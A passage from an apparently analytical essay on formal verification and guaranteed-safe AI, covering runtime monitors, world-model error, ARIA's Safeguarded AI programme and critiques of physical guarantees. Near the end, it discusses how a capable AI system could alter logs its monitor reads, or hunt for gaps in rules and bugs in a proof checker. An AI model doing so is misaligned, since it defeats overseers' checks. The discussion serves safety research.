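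The wet road from the earlier example shows the difference. Full braking there slows the car at 5 m/s² instead of 8, and the car starts 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. It measures its speed every 0.1 s, with a possible error of 0.1 m/s. The braking command is about 0.31, so the model predicts a drop of 0.25 m/s per step, but the real drop is about 0.16. If the readings are accurate, every pair of consecutive readings passes, because the check tolerates a discrepancy of 0.2 m/s. When the monitor uses the history of readings, the discrepancy exceeds 0.2 m/s at the third step, and the monitor raises an alarm after 0.3 s. Full braking then stops the car about 8 m short of the obstacle, which it would hit at 2.3 m/s without the monitor.

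An alarm can also come too late. If the same car starts 10 m from the obstacle, the monitor detects the problem after 0.2 s, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 2.6 m/s, compared with 4.1 m/s without the monitor. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback restores safety after a deviation from the model, but the theorem assumes that the fallback starts when the deviation begins and that the physics follows the model from then on. The second assumption fails here because the road is still wet after the alarm. To rely on the fallback, engineers need a safety margin for the delay and the weaker braking.

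In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With random sensor error, about 6% of the steps that a water-tank monitor accepted were outside the model.

The theorems also assume that no reading is ever off by more than Δ. A larger error may still be detectable if it makes the reading jump farther than a car could move in a tenth of a second, as reflective surfaces did to the LiDAR readings in the F1/10 hallway. A constant error can't be detected this way. If the distance sensor always reads 3 m too long, the reading shrinks exactly as fast as the true distance, so every pair of readings and the whole history fit the equations of motion. Mitsch and Platzer leave faulty readings to sensor fusion, which compares several sensors and works only if they do not share the same error.

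## World-model error in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

A few equations and a few limits on error describe most of what affects a braking car. Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that write software, run power grids or advise people, whose surroundings include markets, institutions and other AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of the idea. Some of its authors are verification researchers, including Sanjit Seshia and Jeannette Wing, who had already written about environment models, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

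### A certificate relative to a model

A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* issues a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may prove that harm never occurs or that its probability stays below a limit. The world model corresponds to the environment model in the braking-car example, and the specification corresponds to the property.

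With a world model, the verifier can check outcomes, such as collisions, as well as outputs. By definition, the model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate what could happen. This conformance requirement is more demanding than the one for a car's brakes because it covers everything the AI system might affect.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The last column of this table is an addition to their scale:

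| Level | World model | Where error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain implicit assumptions | Nobody has written the assumptions down |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The simulator may be wrong without any visible sign |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature | The test covers only what people have already modelled |
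| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts may all overlook the same thing |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Physics does not supply the starting conditions |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | The specification may imply little about harm |

Level 5 removes modelling error by requiring the specification to hold in every possible world. A specification that a program never prints a stored password can meet this requirement, but few statements about harm can. A single system can mix levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

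The proposal distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about the model. Uncertainty is Bayesian when the designers can assign probabilities to the possibilities, and Knightian when they can't, in which case the verifier has to consider every possibility. Uncertainty about human behaviour is mostly Knightian. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, since it would itself amount to a general AI. They suggest assigning each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them.

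They also give a simple formula for passing the model's unreliability on to the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Someone still has to supply a value for ε, the probability of a model error per action. If a system acts once a minute for a year, or 525,600 times, a 99% chance of safety requires ε to be at most about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence from observation alone, engineers would need about 157 million independent minutes without a model error, or roughly 300 years.

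### Safeguarded AI and the Singapore Consensus

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has backed a programme called Safeguarded AI, originally directed by Dalrymple, with £59 million. The first plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes the applied part of the programme, in which nine teams would develop methods for quantitative guarantees.

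The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he abandoned the search for a team to build specialised machine learning because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the abilities he wanted by default. His successor, Nora Ammann, published a revised thesis in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the agency moved the £18 million for machine learning into open-source tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

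ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now focuses its applications on cybersecurity. On the programme's web page, ARIA announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of cyber-physical projects but is letting the first round finish. One first-round team, which models pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, and this gives some idea of the work a world model requires.

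ARIA does not cite the failure of world models as a reason for any of these changes. But a second round of physical applications would have produced evidence of how wrong such models are in practice, and verified software will produce much less.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, set out research priorities after a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They include world models with formal guarantees among the approaches worth pursuing, but describe them as "challenging to construct". They also conclude that current quantitative and formal methods cannot provide strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. They suggest that guarantees could cover some modules of a system, leaving less for people to control.

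### What carries over from small networks

In the F1/10 hallway, nobody modelled the lost LiDAR rays until the car crashed. A world model for a general AI system can omit far more. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes a program that sends a series of ordinary, permitted requests, which happen to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. Engineers could prove that the program follows its specification, because they have access to both, but to prove that it never harms a server elsewhere, they would need a model that includes the bugs of every system it might contact.

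Correct proofs about individual components also may not guarantee that the whole system is safe, as the ACAS Xu collisions showed. Song and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. In a hypothetical power grid with 100 MW in reserve, two AI systems control the charging of electric cars, and each can suddenly raise demand by up to 60 MW. Each system has a correct proof that the reserve is sufficient, based on a world model in which all other demand stays constant. If both add 60 MW at the same time, demand rises by 120 MW and the reserve runs out.

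The proofs would combine if each system were limited to 50 MW and each model allowed the other system to use its full share. But the guarantee would then depend on every large grid user accepting a limit, including those that don't want a certificate.

Perception contracts are a more encouraging precedent because they replace a model that nobody can build with a bound that can be tested. Grid engineers can't model every household, but they can assume that demand never exceeds the forecast by more than 3%, prove the controller safe for any error up to that limit, and check the limit against years of records. This approach needs a measurable quantity and many past cases. Nobody has such records for the release of a new pathogen or for an AI system that influences an election.

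Even good records describe only past conditions, and Peper and colleagues' method requires fresh data for each new environment. A powerful AI system can itself create a new environment, so Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that conditions will shift.

### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

A world model can leave out conditions that affect the outcome, such as a wet road in a model of braking. When an AI system uses the model to choose its actions, those choices affect which of the model's errors it encounters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

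Suppose a system compares 1,000 plans for running a warehouse, of which 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. According to the world model, all the safe plans and 1% of the dangerous ones meet the specification. On average, one dangerous plan gets a certificate. If the system picked a certified plan at random, it would pick a dangerous one about 0.1% of the time.

But a dangerous plan may look better than a safe one because it saves time, for example by skipping an inspection. In the extreme case, every dangerous plan looks better than every safe one, so the system chooses a dangerous plan whenever at least one has a certificate. If the model's errors are independent, the probability is

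1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

| How the system chooses among certified plans | Chance that the plan is dangerous |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.1% |
| Best-looking plan, with 100 dangerous candidates | 63% |
| Best-looking plan, with 1,000 dangerous candidates | Over 99.99% |

The verifier makes no mistake in any of these cases, and an exact solver would issue the same certificates. A more thorough search increases the danger because it evaluates more plans that the model could be wrong about. If dangerous plans looked no better than safe ones, choosing the best-looking plan would be no riskier than choosing at random. Real planning problems presumably lie somewhere in between.

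This also undermines the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ. If testers sampled certified plans at random and found 99.9% of them safe, they might set ε to 0.1%. That figure is correct for random plans but far too low for the plans that the planner chooses. To get a useful ε, engineers have to measure it on the planner's chosen plans and repeat the measurement whenever the planner improves.

Dalrymple and colleagues reduce one form of this pressure by requiring a specification that the system can satisfy completely. Once a plan meets the safety limit, the system gains nothing by lowering the predicted risk further. It may still rank the certified plans by their benefits, as in the warehouse.

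### The dispute over physical guarantees

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has an adequate symbolic description of the physical world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that internal bugs would not make its software fail, but no proof covered the landing. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

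He expects the most serious AI threats to be even harder to model. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need starting data, and mapping just one-millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes.

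A reader objected on the same page that the proposals are narrower than this. Guaranteeing that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens does not require a simulated body, because the synthesiser can compare each order with a list. The objection is fair, but this narrower guarantee does not cover dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues more generally that with a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone must show that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend that effort listing the threats and asking directly why each would or wouldn't occur.

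Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that testing avoids assumptions, but it does not show that a certificate is worth the effort of producing it when the explicit assumptions are doubtful.

Their other answer is that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans reliably. If an AI system can predict the world well enough to do this, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the system only has to predict what matters to its plan. It could make a profitable trade without predicting who will lose their job as a result, and a safety specification may be about such side effects. People would also have to extract the system's knowledge in a form they could check.

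Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote an earlier proposal with Max Tegmark, argued in reply to Dickson in the LessWrong discussion that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. People trust about five million bridges, whose designers followed precise rules and knew where their equations applied. An AI system could design a bridge and prove in Lean that the design obeys those rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer.

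A proof that a bridge design follows the rules would be useful, but confidence that such bridges stand up comes from the theory and experience behind the rules. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood them better. Models of the physical world can evidently become very good, but bridge builders had many failures to learn from, and nobody wants to improve a model of AI catastrophes by learning from actual catastrophes.

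In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated method that turned a network trained to add numbers into Python code. Researchers then proved in Dafny, a verification language, that the code adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark concludes that general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, like a drug sold without them. But addition has an exact definition, so his example avoids the difficulty Dickson raises.

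Some critics claim that the limits are fundamental. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues this partly because even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, but exact tools now solve many instances within two minutes. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant behaviour. However, the theorem shows only that a verifier cannot prove a behaviour to be both compliant and highly complex, which leaves open whether it could prove compliance alone.

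### Deliberately conservative models

Designers can make a conforming model as permissive as they like, but the verifier may then approve nothing useful. Suppose the braking car's model allows a pedestrian at the kerb to step into the road at any moment. If the car brakes at its full 8 m/s² with no delay, it can stop within 4 m only from 8 m/s (29 km/h) or less, so it has to slow to that speed before it comes within 4 m of anyone. This restriction might be acceptable in a city.

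The same approach works badly for a chatbot. If the world model allows a reader to do anything with an answer, some reader could misuse almost any answer, so the verifier approves almost none. The designers can exclude the more unusual behaviours, but then the guarantee again depends on a claim about what people do.

Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI system did nothing. This would avoid blaming a chatbot for harm that a reader would have caused anyway. But it requires the world model to predict what that reader would have done without the chatbot's answer, which nobody can observe.

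### Many models instead of one

A second world model can catch dangerous plans that the first one misses. Suppose each model in the warehouse example wrongly approves 1% of the dangerous plans and their mistakes are independent. Only 0.01% of dangerous plans pass both models, and the planner's chance of choosing a dangerous plan falls from 63% to about 1%. If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the chance is still 39%. Models trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes.

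*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a stricter method called safe policy improvement. The system keeps every model that is consistent with its data, and changes its behaviour only if the new behaviour is better under all of them. Delgrange's example is a delivery robot that has rarely used a certain shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts the robot has never seen may be using it. With so little data, the remaining models should still include some in which the shortcut is dangerous, so the robot keeps to the main corridor.

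This protects the robot only if some candidate model includes forklifts or something that behaves like them. The guarantee is also relative to the old behaviour, so it offers little assurance of safety if that behaviour was already unsafe. Delgrange adds that existing methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general settings.

Dalrymple and colleagues hope to learn a probability distribution over world models by Bayesian inference. Although exact inference is usually intractable, approximations get closer to the right distribution with more computation. The extra computation helps weight the candidate models correctly, but it can't assign probability to a kind of event that none of them can represent.

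### Monitoring with a fallback

Ammann describes control systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and a certificate for how the three behave together. The monitor checks whether new observations fit the model of the environment, much as ModelPlex does for a car. This seems sensible for a power grid, because operators can measure the grid continuously and the backup can disconnect some of the load.

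A backup controller works only when the deviation from the model's prediction becomes visible in time. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner takes it, and by the time the robot reacts, it is too close to stop. A backup controller also cannot undo some actions, such as leaking a password or publishing the genome of a dangerous virus. Such actions have to be checked beforehand, when the only evidence is the model's own prediction.

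An AI system may also be able to influence what the monitor observes. For example, a capable system with network access might alter a log. The world model therefore has to include the monitor's own software and data connections.

Song and colleagues cite Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls. A simple backup can partly avoid this requirement by allowing only a few actions, such as stopping. This works only if stopping is safe, as it is for most warehouse robots but not for an aircraft in flight.

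### Domains with well-tested physics

Omohundro argues that known physics already accounts for everything in ordinary human experience, so engineers can build on it with confidence. Others in the LessWrong discussion accept much of this but deny that it helps verification. Engineers rarely derive a material's behaviour from fundamental equations. They use approximations that suit one application and measurements made at a larger scale. One commenter doubts that someone who knew only quantum field theory could predict how water freezes under pressure.

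Omohundro replies that a proof does not require a simulation. For example, conservation of energy limits the motion of a weight on a spring for all time. The invariants in the ACAS X proofs work in the same way. But the spring proof assumes that nobody pushes the weight, so it still depends on the model's assumptions about the surroundings.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that are not contained in the laws of physics, so people have to infer them from data.

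The restriction is much more convincing for hardware and software that people design themselves. Omohundro aims to protect infrastructure against attack by AI, for example by proving that a device doesn't leak cryptographic keys. ARIA's move to cybersecurity follows similar reasoning. As a precedent, Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA (2026) says that proof confines a system's behaviour to its specification, but accepts that attackers could still use routes other than software. An opponent of Omohundro's similarly argues that AI could act outside whatever infrastructure people had protected.

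### When proofs become cheap

AI systems are getting much better at writing proofs. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* examines whether they can now secure industry-grade software, and the agency has planned projects in eight-week sprints so that it can adjust their aims as the technology improves. Ammann expects that as proof gets easier, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The remaining doubt in the risk inequality would then lie increasingly in P(not A).

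Faster proofs can also improve the model indirectly. If a proof takes minutes instead of months, engineers can repeat it after every revision, remove each assumption in turn to see whether it matters, and check a plan against hundreds of models instead of one. Few projects could do this when experts wrote proofs by hand.

AI systems can also write the world models. Delgrange proposes a loop in which a language model drafts a specification and a small program that represents the environment, a verifier looks for counterexamples, and the language model revises its draft. If a corridor in a warehouse is blocked, the system can produce a new world model after a few observations. The verifier can detect that a draft contradicts itself or fails its specification, but not that it omits part of the real environment, such as the warehouse's forklifts.

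The two tasks differ mainly in feedback. Dalrymple points out in the 2025 interview that a trusted proof checker gives an AI system feedback that is hard to game, because a proof has to cover every case. A world model has no such checker. Engineers can test its predictions against new data, but these tests provide little evidence about rare events or actions that nobody has tried.

If the same AI system also writes the world model it plans with, its blind spots will probably affect both the model and the plan. Omohundro wants infrastructure to refuse any request from an AI system unless it comes with a proof that the request obeys the rules. That would give the system a reason to search for gaps in the rules and bugs in the checker. The flaw that let Lean's kernel accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture would matter far more there than in a proof about a car's brakes. Ammann lists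 the reliability of the AI systems that do this work as an open question, and asks whether people can assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
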